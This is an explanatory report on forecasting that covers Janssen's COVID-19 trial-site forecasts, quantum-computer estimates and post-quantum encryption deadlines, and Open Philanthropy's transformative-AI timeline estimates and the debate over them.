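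Janssen had the option of combining forecasts from several models instead of choosing one model. *Ensemble forecast modeling for the design of COVID-19 vaccine efficacy trials* (Dean, Pastore Y Piontti and colleagues, 2020) recommended choosing sites with an ensemble, which combines projections from independent groups. Ensembles usually do at least as well as the individual models in them, according to *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health*, although the best single model sometimes does better. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already included DELPHI in its ensemble, as Bertsimas's group notes in *Where to locate COVID-19 mass vaccination facilities?* (2021).

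### The weeks and volunteers saved

The Janssen paper credits the forecasts with shortening the trial by six to eight weeks, or about 33%, and cutting enrolment by 15,000, or about 25%. The 25% matches Janssen's original plan to enrol 60,000 people, and Johnson & Johnson announced that the trial was full at about 45,000. *2022 Edelman Finalist*, a summary from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, likewise describes the trial as finishing about six weeks ahead of its "original timeline". The savings therefore appear to be the difference between the plan and the outcome. The plan is a poor guide to how the trial would have gone without the forecasts, because anything else that went better than planned also counts as a saving.

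The original plan may also have already taken the forecast's benefits into account. Georgia Bio's *For Covid-19 Vaccine, J&J Plans 60,000-Subject Pivotal Trial* reports that J&J was using epidemiology and modelling to find places with high infection rates when it still intended to enrol 60,000 people. If the planners had counted on those high rates, something else must explain why they later needed fewer volunteers.

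The most likely explanation is that the pandemic got worse than almost anyone had expected. Of Covasim's 45 wrong projections, 78% were too low, so about 35 of the 72 candidate places had more cases than the model's highest scenario. GMA Network reported that when the company cut its target to about 40,000 in December, it cited the high incidence "among the general population". Good site selection would also have raised the number of cases among volunteers, but a surge of that size would have helped a trial in badly chosen places too.

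The cut in enrolment ended recruitment early. Laing (2020) reports in *Inside J&J's Latam COVID vaccine trial, a rush to recruit is followed* that researchers in six Latin American countries had 48 hours to finish recruiting. The cut may not have brought the first results forward, because the company still expected them in late January. The trial had also lost time in October, when the company paused all dosing after a participant fell ill (Johnson & Johnson, 2020).

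The evidence that Janssen used the forecasts is much stronger than the evidence for how much they saved. Khan confirmed their use as the customer, though she also ran the project. Houdroge and colleagues, who had a rival model, name MIT's model, DELPHI, as one of several that Janssen considered, although one of the colleagues worked for Johnson & Johnson. But by their account, even without DELPHI, Janssen would still have had Covasim's projections for 13 Brazilian cities and five South African provinces, so it might well have opened sites in both countries anyway.

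Sites in Brazil and South Africa gave Janssen early data on how its vaccine performed against new variants, and the Janssen paper counts this among DELPHI's benefits. DELPHI did not forecast variants, so this was a fortunate by-product, though Khan suggests that high infection rates often indicate a variant, in which case looking for high rates would tend to find variants too.

The forecasts probably saved some time, perhaps anywhere from a few days to several weeks. Janssen could have narrowed that range by listing, in August 2020, the sites it would have chosen from current case counts alone, and later comparing autumn infection rates there with those at the sites it opened.

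### Why Janssen could use the forecast

The MIT group knew who would use its forecasts and by when. Khan's team had to choose sites before September, so the modellers could concentrate on infection rates during the trial and on places where Janssen could work. A general forecast that the pandemic would worsen in the autumn would not have helped the team choose between two cities.

The choice also depended directly on the forecast rates, but even large errors in them would not necessarily have changed it. If DELPHI had forecast twice the true rate everywhere, the ranking of sites would have stayed the same. Errors that differed between places were more harmful, so it was very important to guess each government's policy correctly.

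Janssen did not need much confidence in the model to act on it, because it had to open sites somewhere and a site chosen by forecast cost about as much as one chosen another way. If the forecasts had proved useless, the company would mainly have lost the benefit of choosing sites by a better method. It could also check earlier forecasts against new case counts throughout the summer and change its list until it had committed money and staff to a site.

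Choosing the trial sites had almost no effect on the infections DELPHI was forecasting, because a trial with 45,000 volunteers in several countries is too small to change the course of an epidemic. The infection rates that followed were therefore a fair test of the forecasts. They would not have been if a government had used the forecasts to decide on a lockdown, because a lockdown can change infection rates.

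## Quantum computers and the deadlines for replacing encryption

Janssen could check its epidemic forecasts against new case counts throughout the summer of 2020, but there is no similar check on forecasts of when a quantum computer will break today's encryption, because no such machine exists. Organisations need so long to replace their encryption that they have to start years before one exists. Between March and June 2026, Google, the internet company Cloudflare and the American government all set earlier dates for finishing the work. Around the same time, physicists published much lower estimates of how large a machine an attacker would need.

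### What the machine would break

Public-key encryption lets two computers that share no secret agree on one over a line that others can monitor. In RSA, the best-known version, each user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can find the primes can read the messages sent to that user. In RSA-2048, the published number is 617 digits long. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that the best known attack would take an ordinary computer about 2¹¹² operations, which is far too many to carry out.

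In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a much faster way to factor numbers with a quantum computer, which works by finding the period of a repeating sequence. For example, when the powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49, which leaves a remainder of 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. An ordinary computer can't find the period for a 617-digit number, but a large quantum computer could. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, which uses shorter keys and protects much of the internet.

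An adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer can break the encryption, so data that must stay secret for a long time is already exposed. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a software update, are safe until someone has such a computer. The replacements for today's encryption and signatures are called post-quantum cryptography, and the American standards agency NIST approved the first three standards in 2024.

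### Mosca's rule

Michele Mosca, a professor at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple rule for when to start. An organisation should act now if

years the data must stay secret + years migration takes > years until the machine exists.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, switching to new encryption takes 7, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption is 15 years away. The first two periods total 17 years, so the hospital is already two years late and should start now. A record it sends under the old encryption six years from now will still need protection for a year after the computer arrives.

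The arrival date is uncertain, so the hospital should consider several possible dates. The probabilities below are invented, but those for the two earlier dates are close to experts' estimates in surveys.

| Machine arrives in | Probability | Years of future records exposed if migration starts now | If it starts in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30% | 7 | 10 |
| 15 years | 30% | 2 | 5 |
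| 25 years | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | – | **2.7** | **4.5** |

There is a 60% chance that waiting three years exposes three more years of records. By the cost-loss rule, the hospital should start now if protecting those records is worth more on average than waiting would save. Someone who put only the average arrival date, 17.5 years away, into Mosca's rule would miss that chance and conclude that the hospital can wait.

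For most signatures the first term of the rule is zero, so the hospital needs to start only if the machine could arrive before the hospital finishes migrating. The decision about secret records depends on the chance of a machine within about 17 years, compared with about seven for signatures. News that makes a very early machine more likely can therefore greatly change plans for signatures while hardly affecting the case for protecting secrets, which was already strong.

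### How large a machine

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are prone to frequent errors. Engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into each logical qubit so that the machine can detect and correct these errors. This is why estimates of the number of physical qubits needed are so large.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking one RSA-2048 key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. The estimate assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each linked only to its neighbours, with one error per thousand operations and a microsecond for each round of error correction. Six years later, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) made the same assumptions and arrived at 897,864 qubits and about five days, which it rounded up to a million and a week.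 The reduction in qubits therefore came entirely from better methods, mainly approximate arithmetic that needs less memory, denser storage for idle qubits, and a more efficient way to prepare the special quantum states that the calculation uses up.

Much of Gidney's reduction in qubits came from letting the calculation run longer. The number of qubits fell 22-fold, but the calculation takes 15 times as long, so qubits multiplied by time fell by only about a third. The reduction still helps an attacker, who can wait five days for a valuable key but can't break it with a machine that is too small.

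Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten on the same hardware. In February 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues) reported a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits, but it links each qubit to others further away than Gidney's does, which allows more efficient error-correcting codes.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026) estimated that a machine of the kind Gidney assumed could break a common elliptic-curve key with fewer than half a million qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. The team, mostly from Google, withheld the details so that attackers could not use them, and published a cryptographic proof that it had the central part of the calculation.

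At almost the same time, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* that a machine made of 11,000 to 14,000 atoms that lasers can move around could break RSA-2048, but that the calculation would take years. Most of the team work at Oratomic, a company founded to build such machines, or at the California Institute of Technology. In May, *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) proposed a much larger atomic machine. The lowest recent figure for a short calculation comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), which assumes superconducting qubits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

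| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid |
| Gidney, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Longer-range links |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256-bit | Under 500,000 | About 20 minutes | Superconducting grid |
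| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256-bit | Up to 26,000 | About 10 days | Movable atoms |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |

Only the three rows for the superconducting grid describe the same hardware, and one of those is for a different key. The other reductions depend partly on hardware that engineers have not yet built at scale. Existing machines are far smaller than any in the table. According to Cain and colleagues, the most advanced processors have at most a few hundred qubits, and physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms in an array but have not yet computed with them.

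How far a smaller requirement brings the date forward depends on how fast the machines grow. If the largest useful machine doubles in size every year, a 20-fold cut brings the date forward by a little over four years. If it doubles every two years, the date moves by almost nine. But this holds only if size is the main obstacle, and only for a forecaster who had not expected the cut. Cain and colleagues count a fall in the requirement of five orders of magnitude over two decades, or about tenfold every four years, including their own result. The improvement between 2019 and 2025 was no faster than that, so Gidney's paper gave anyone who had already projected the trend little reason to change their date.

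### What the experts expect

In the best-known survey, Mosca and Piani ask experts when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. The 26 experts in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* gave, on average, a 28% to 49% chance within 10 years and 51% to 70% within 15. Each expert chose a range of probabilities, and the two figures in each pair are the averages of the low and high ends of those ranges. A year earlier, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) reported 19% to 34% within 10 years.

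This change implies a likelihood ratio of between 1.7 and 1.9, a modest update for a year that included Gidney's paper and good experimental results. Some of the change may not reflect experts changing their minds. Ivezic (2026), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?*, points out that the number of respondents fell from 32 to 26 and that the middle range on the form runs from 30% to 70%, so a few people can noticeably move the average. The experts also read the same papers, so their answers provide much less evidence than 26 independent forecasts would. They answered before the papers of early 2026 appeared, and the next survey may well show earlier dates.

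The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, which sells quantum-safe products. Their figures are broadly in line with other forecasts, though. In January 2025 a researcher who co-wrote a German government study, replying to confusion over which forecasts counted as conservative, wrote that code-breaking quantum computers would very probably exist within 16 years. In the same thread, Bernstein (2025), in *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"*, noted that readers can easily misunderstand the labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic", because an early machine is good news for the physicists building it but bad news for security.

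### Which deadlines moved

Most official deadlines set before 2026 were for 2035. The American government adopted that date as a national goal in 2022, as the Czech site Root.cz reported in *Federální orgány Spojených států musejí přejít na postkvantové šifrování do roku 2030*. The National Security Agency (NSA) used the same date for national security systems. NIST's 2024 draft would discourage the old methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035.

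| Set in | By | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | White House and NSA | 2035 |
| 2024 | NIST (draft) | Discouraged after 2030, forbidden after 2035 |
| March 2025 | UK National Cyber Security Centre | Highest priorities by 2031, everything by 2035 |
| 2025 | European Union | Critical infrastructure by the end of 2030 |
| 2025 | Canada | High-priority federal systems by the end of 2031 |
| 25 March 2026 | Google | 2029 |
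| 7 April 2026 | Cloudflare | 2029 |
| 22 June 2026 | White House | Important federal systems: keys by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |

Gidney endorsed NIST's deadlines of 2030 and 2035, and his 2025 estimate did not lead him to ask for earlier ones. He explained that he did not expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but preferred "security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

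Google was the first to set a new target in 2026. The Quantum Insider's *Google Shortens Timeline for Quantum-Safe Encryption Transition* (2026) reports that the company previously had no official date for the transition and had followed NIST's, which people generally took to mean 2030. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* attributes the new target to progress in hardware, in error correction and in estimates of the resources needed for factoring.

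Google announced its target on 25 March, about six days before the papers from Google and Oratomic came out. Cloudflare wrote that the results in these papers had prompted Google's decision, and EFF, an American digital-rights group, also attributed it to the two papers. Google's security staff could easily have known about their colleagues' work, but there is no public evidence that they had already seen Oratomic's.

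The link is clearest for Cloudflare, which named both papers as reasons for its new target a week after they appeared (Cloudflare, 2026). But Cloudflare also deferred to Google. It inferred from Google's new emphasis on signatures that Google was worried about a quantum computer that could break them as early as 2030, and argued that everyone should listen when people who build quantum computers start to replace their own signatures. Google's decision was additional evidence only to the extent that it reflected something Cloudflare had not already read in the papers, such as unpublished progress on hardware.

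The evidence that the estimates influenced the American government is much weaker. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order, requires the earlier dates without citing any estimate. It refers to adversaries who may be collecting data now, a danger that officials had known about for years. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a fact sheet, gives only the general reason that quantum technology is evolving. The order came 12 weeks after the two papers, so they could have influenced it. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *From Strategy to Implementation* notes that the administration had already committed to the migration in its cyber strategy of March 2026. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* says it is no coincidence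 that the 2030 date matches the European one. Without drafts or internal documents, nobody outside the government can tell how much the estimates mattered.

### Were the revisions proportionate?

The justification for moving the American deadline four to five years earlier came mostly from evidence the government had before 2026, rather than from the few papers that seemed to prompt the change. The old deadline was already hard to defend. A message sent at the end of 2034 that has to stay secret for 10 years needs protection until the end of 2044. The 2024 survey gave a 19% to 34% chance that the machine would exist by about the time the migration finished, and many of those messages would still have needed to be secret years later. Even under the new deadline, a similar message sent in December 2030 has to stay secret until the end of 2040, and the latest survey gives a better than even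 chance that the machine will exist by then.

Google's target is only about a year earlier than the date it had been following, so the change needed little new evidence. Cloudflare's target depends more on the 2026 papers because it mainly concerns signatures, and, as Cloudflare acknowledges, replacing signatures early brings no benefit if a quantum computer that can break them is still many years away. Signatures were the larger gap because more than 65% of the human traffic through Cloudflare's network already used post-quantum encryption.

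Suppose Cloudflare's engineers had given a 5% chance of a machine by the end of 2030 and raised it to 15% after reading the papers, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. That seems a little high, because estimates have fallen for 20 years and similar papers could easily have appeared even if the machine were still 15 years away. A ratio of 2 would give about 10%. That may still be enough to justify the target, because a forged signature could let an attacker into a system or install malicious software on many computers at once, and the company would have to replace its signatures eventually anyway. Cloudflare also divided the work into stages with dates in 2026, 2027 and 2028, which it can change as it learns more.

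Cloudflare's stronger claim, that the papers had brought the machine's expected date forward "significantly" from the usual 2035 or later, needs more support. The papers show that a smaller machine would be enough, if it works as assumed, but they give much less information about when anyone will build it.

### The sceptics' case

The main technical doubt concerns error correction. Gidney's calculation requires each logical qubit to fail no more than about once in 10¹⁵ rounds, though it is built from physical qubits that fail once in a thousand operations. Even at that rate, about 7% of the 12-hour runs would contain an error. Experiments have achieved far less. Ivezic describes a Google chip on which a logical qubit survived a little more than twice as long as the best physical one.

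The usual reply is that progress need not be gradual. Once physical error rates are below a threshold, adding more physical qubits to each logical qubit makes its error rate fall exponentially, and several groups have now worked below that threshold. But the estimates assume that this will continue in machines a thousand times larger and that errors will follow a simple pattern. The atomic design from Cain and colleagues also assumes that a round of error correction takes one millisecond, while a recent experiment needed several. Babbush and colleagues doubt that the design from Webster and colleagues would be easier to build, despite its low qubit count, because each qubit would need ten connections and nobody has an efficient decoder for the design's errors. They think half a million qubits on a simple grid is probably more feasible.

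Cloudflare argues that sceptics can dismiss the recent progress only if they believe that all of the competing approaches will fail. If five approaches each had a 60% chance of failing by 2035 and were independent, the chance of all five failing would be only 8%. But they are not independent, because they all need error correction on a scale that nobody has reached, so the chance that they all fail could be much higher.

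Moving early also has drawbacks. The new methods need more computing resources, and some may turn out to be weak. Two Belgian researchers broke one candidate, SIKE, in 62 minutes without a quantum computer, according to Techzine. An organisation can reduce this risk by using the old and new encryption together, so that an attacker has to break both, and by building systems in which either one is easy to replace. The demand on staff time is harder to avoid. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio argues that protecting today's people and systems is the more immediate problem, since thieves don't need a quantum computer to break in. A rushed migration could take staff away from that work and introduce new faults. This argument supports starting with long-lived secrets and important signing keys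 more strongly than it supports delaying the whole migration.

### Who has to act

Most people who must carry out these migrations are not quantum specialists. The American order requires every federal agency to appoint someone to lead the work, and banks, hospitals and software companies must find their own people. Some clearly rely on quantum experts. HSBC's *Increasing focus on quantum timelines demands a disciplined response* describes a bank-wide migration programme and lists Mosca and Piani's survey in its references.

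Business executives seem to expect a quantum computer that can break encryption much sooner than experts do. TechRound reports a 2025 survey by the consultancy Bain in which 71% of executives expected quantum attacks within five years. In the 2024 expert survey, even the high average put the chance within five years at about 14%. The two questions differ, and some executives may have counted the recording of encrypted data as an attack, but this probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. An executive who expects an attack that soon might pay to replace every digital signature in the company in a hurry.

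Non-specialists can contribute more here than in most forecasts, because two of the three numbers in Mosca's rule describe their own organisation. A bank knows better than a physicist how long its records must stay secret, and it can find out how long migration takes by listing its systems and converting a few. If it discovers that the work will take 10 years instead of seven, it has as much reason to start earlier as it would if the quantum computer were expected three years sooner.

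## Open Philanthropy's estimates of when transformative AI would arrive, 2016 to 2022

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who led the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years and made the risks of AI a top priority for the organization. He had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and had no background in AI. He also had no established field of experts to consult, because hardly anyone had seriously studied when AI might transform the world. In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra produced a far more detailed estimate, with a median near 2050.

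That median now looks late to most people who follow the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that mistaken long timelines had controlled how the foundation spent its money. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warned about advanced AI long before Open Philanthropy did and sought grants from the foundation.

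### A 10% chance within 20 years

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave three more specific tests, and AI had to pass only one of them to count as transformative. The first was whether it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that causes such a change. The second was whether it could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment or more than half of all wages in 2016, at about the cost of human workers. The third was whether it could cause the change directly, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons. AI could pass one of these tests and still be worse than people at many things.

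Karnofsky thought that a thorough investigation would probably put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and was highly confident that it would put the chance at 1% or more. He gave limited weight to surveys. The best one, from 2014, had asked leading researchers when there would be a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. Computers might already have matched the brain's processing power, but he thought this was little help in predicting when AI would match the brain's abilities.

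He relied more on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young AI researchers and friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. With three other researchers, they listed the kinds of reasoning that AI could not yet reproduce. The list was not obviously long, and no item on it clearly needed decades of trial and error. Together, the six researchers' views pointed to at least a 10% chance.

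Recent progress made this easier to believe. Between 2010 and 2015, the error rate of the best program in an image-recognition contest fell from 28.2% to 3.6%, below a trained human's 5.1%. Deep learning, the method behind most of that improvement, had also produced better programs for recognizing speech and playing Go and Atari games. If one general method worked on such different problems, a few more discoveries of the same kind might be enough.

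The size of this update depends on the starting probability. Karnofsky noted that two comparable transitions had occurred in about 10,000 years. At that rate, the chance of another in any 20 years is 0.4%, and raising it to 10% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 28. But one of the two began within the last 300 years, and a rate of one every 300 years gives a chance of nearly 7%, which a ratio of 1.6 would raise to 10%. The second rate is generous, because it counts only from just before the industrial revolution. Starting from 2% would require a ratio of about five, which seems fair given the progress of those years.

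The six advisers' agreement was weaker evidence than six independent forecasts would have been. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, their forecasts were equivalent to only one and a half independent ones. Karnofsky knew that the advisers were not a representative group, and he tried to find critics. He reports in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the foundation asked 35 other researchers to talk and held 25 conversations. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, although a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be sceptical declined to talk.

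Karnofsky also argued that nobody had a solid justification for a figure below 10%, but this does not by itself justify a higher one. His better argument was that he would have gone well below 10% if the list of unsolved problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had been more doubtful.

### What the estimate changed

Karnofsky wrote in both posts that if he had thought transformative AI had a negligible chance of arriving within 20 years, AI would still have been one of the foundation's causes, but it would have ranked lower. Because he wrote this when he announced the decision, it is much stronger evidence than a later recollection, though he was still explaining a choice he had already made.

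The estimate mattered for two reasons. Karnofsky thought philanthropy often takes decades to produce results, so a 20-year deadline was urgent for a foundation. He had also doubted that technical research could help, because AI might work quite differently by the time it became dangerous. That objection was weaker if transformative AI might arrive while the methods of the time were still in use.

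Karnofsky had already changed his mind for other reasons. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he writes that he had assumed experts must have strong arguments against MIRI's warnings, since so few of them endorsed them. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made a similar case, and Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, the book drew wide attention, and he found the criticisms unconvincing. After a conference on AI risk in early 2015, he concluded that most experts had not thought about the problem.

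He calls this the most important factor. He changed his view of when transformative AI would arrive later in 2015, after he had accepted that the risk was real. The forecast therefore raised the ranking of a cause that already interested him, and was probably not the reason he first considered it.

The foundation at first committed mainly senior staff time, because Karnofsky saw few grants that were ready to make. Larger sums followed, including $30 million to OpenAI. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* dates that grant to 2016, while a participant in the 2025 debate dates it to 2017. The size of such a grant does not show how much the forecast contributed to the decision. A funder who expected transformative AI in 40 years might also have wanted a relationship with a leading laboratory, and the number of organisations that could use the money was growing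 anyway.

### How the biological anchors report worked

Cotra asked how much computation training transformative AI would take, and when someone could afford it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* quotes her main assumptions.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Nobody knew how many more a transformative system would need, so she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

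| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods (operations) | Requirement halves every | Greatest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a human brain computes as a person grows up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Brain-like network, tasks lasting seconds | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
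| Brain-like network, tasks of medium length | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-like network, tasks lasting years | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Everything that animal brains computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The second step accounted for algorithmic progress. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good system with less computation, so Cotra reduced each requirement over time, up to a limit. The third step estimated how much computation a developer could afford, given the price of computation and how much companies would spend on it. Spending could rise quickly for some years, but not beyond what the world economy could support.

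Finally, she combined the probability distributions around the anchors' medians, weighting each anchor by how plausible she found it. Suppose a developer could afford 10³² operations in 2040, and 40% of the combined distribution lay at or below that amount after allowing for better algorithms. The chance of transformative AI by 2040 would then be 40%.

The resulting median was about 2050. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that could speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year, if people used it everywhere it was profitable.

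Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, found the method useful even though he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. His published estimates that year gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He had announced the same estimate for 2036 in 2016, so more than five years of further work, including Cotra's report, had not visibly changed the figure that first raised the cause's ranking. In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate earlier, to 2040.

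### Where the estimate went wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, the writer Scott Alexander looked for the error using a 2025 review by John Crox. Crox had compared Cotra's assumptions, and those of a later model by her colleague Tom Davidson, with data from the research group Epoch AI. Effective computation is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7.

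Most of the gap came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the expected 30%. The rest came from raw computation, which Alexander says grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. Cotra and Davidson had also expected a factor of 3.6, but for algorithms and raw computation combined. If both figures are right, they had expected raw computation alone to grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

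These rates compound over the roughly twelve orders of magnitude from GPT-3 up to the middle of Cotra's range.

| Algorithms improve each year by a factor of | Raw computation grows by | Effective computation grows by | Years to grow 10¹²-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (expected) | 2.8 (expected) | 3.6 | 22 |
| 1.7 (if the requirement halves every 16 months) | 2.8 | 4.7 | 18 |
| 3.0 (actual) | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13 |
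| 3.0 (actual) | 3.6 (actual) | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting only the figure for algorithms removes nine of the ten years. The first row gives a date near 2042, earlier than Cotra's median, partly because it assumes growth never slows. When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative system because nobody could yet test one, whereas researchers in image recognition could work directly towards a simple test. But Alexander reports that later research found algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks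 than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

The table also shows that her caution caused only part of the error. Without it, she would have used the second row, which is still six years slower than the last. Her limits on algorithmic progress would also have been a problem, because a threefold improvement each year reaches a 1,000-fold limit in just over six years.

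Cotra's estimate was reasonable as a first attempt, and she explained it clearly enough for others to find the error. Its main fault was overconfidence. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised it for treating important rates as single fixed values. A range of 1.3 to 3.0 for algorithmic progress would have put much more probability on the 2030s.

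Her date may still turn out to be right, even though the assumed rate of algorithmic progress was wrong. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that economic growth of 20% or 30% a year is an extreme standard, and he still expected AI to meet it around 2045.

### Whether the method was sound

Alexander thinks the report's model is good but one input was badly wrong. Yudkowsky thinks the method could never have worked, because AI need not gain its abilities the way brains did, so the amount of computation used in evolution or a lifetime is a poor guide to how much AI needs. He had also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant.

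The evolution anchor is the easiest to criticize. Nearly all the computation it counts took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms, and it is hard to see why their nervous systems should help predict when an invention will arrive. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that the result barely changes if only the most plausible one remains. This shows that including the evolution anchor did little to distort the result, but not that the remaining anchor, a brain-like network that can plan over hours or days, was a good guide.

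Progress since 2020 partly supports the method, because AI has improved roughly as its developers added computation. Alexander accepts that a new technique changed the trend in 2024, when models began to use much more computation while answering a question. He doesn't think this was the kind of break that Yudkowsky predicted. People who think it was will give the report less credit.

Another objection is that the framework could support almost any date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, praised Cotra's model and got a median of around 2030 with his own inputs. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that can give either 2030 or 2050, when people may be choosing inputs to match their intuitions. A model can still be useful if it shows which input people disagree about, and within a few years this one let critics identify algorithmic progress as a weak point.

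Two commenters on LessWrong debated how much such an argument should change anyone's views. One said that speculative arguments exist for every possible date, so finding another is very weak evidence. The other, a researcher who had worked at an institute that Open Philanthropy funded, replied that someone with almost no prior opinion can reasonably change it a lot after hearing even an error-prone argument. The researcher agreed that a large update would usually be a mistake if the framework were only the clearest hypothesis available, but thought it had a fair chance of being roughly right.

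Yudkowsky's own dates are harder to check for accuracy. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, though he said at the time that it was not very serious. He maintains that saying "I don't know" would have been better than publishing a detailed estimate that was wrong.

### Did long timelines control the money?

Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on the views in Cotra's report and in a report by Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk of catastrophe from AI at about 5%. He asked for evidence that anyone who expected AI sooner had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. He said private disagreement among the staff would not count.

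In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the same researcher agreed with Yudkowsky that the foundation's view around 2020 was roughly a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin. But he doubted that this made much difference to its grants for technical research, because people prefer to work on scenarios in which AI arrives early, which they find easier to influence. Another commenter thought that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier dates or higher risks than Yudkowsky described.

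For example, suppose a foundation thinks there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, and a grant would do five times as much good in that case. Early arrival then contributes 1.0 to the grant's expected value (0.2 × 5) and late arrival contributes 0.8 (0.8 × 1). The foundation should favour projects designed for an early arrival, even though it thinks a late one is four times as likely.

The same arithmetic supports part of Yudkowsky's complaint. If the chance of an early arrival rises from 20% to 50%, the value of the grant rises from 1.8 to 3.0. The foundation would still favour the same kind of project, but it would have reason to spend more on AI and to act more urgently. The replies mostly concern which projects the foundation chose, so a forecast that put the arrival too late could still have reduced its total spending on AI.

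Everyone in this argument had a stake in it. Yudkowsky's institute had sought money from the foundation, and its critics had treated his warnings as extreme. The defenders included people who had made the grants or received them. They were also recalling events from at least three years earlier, after AI had advanced far faster than most people had expected.

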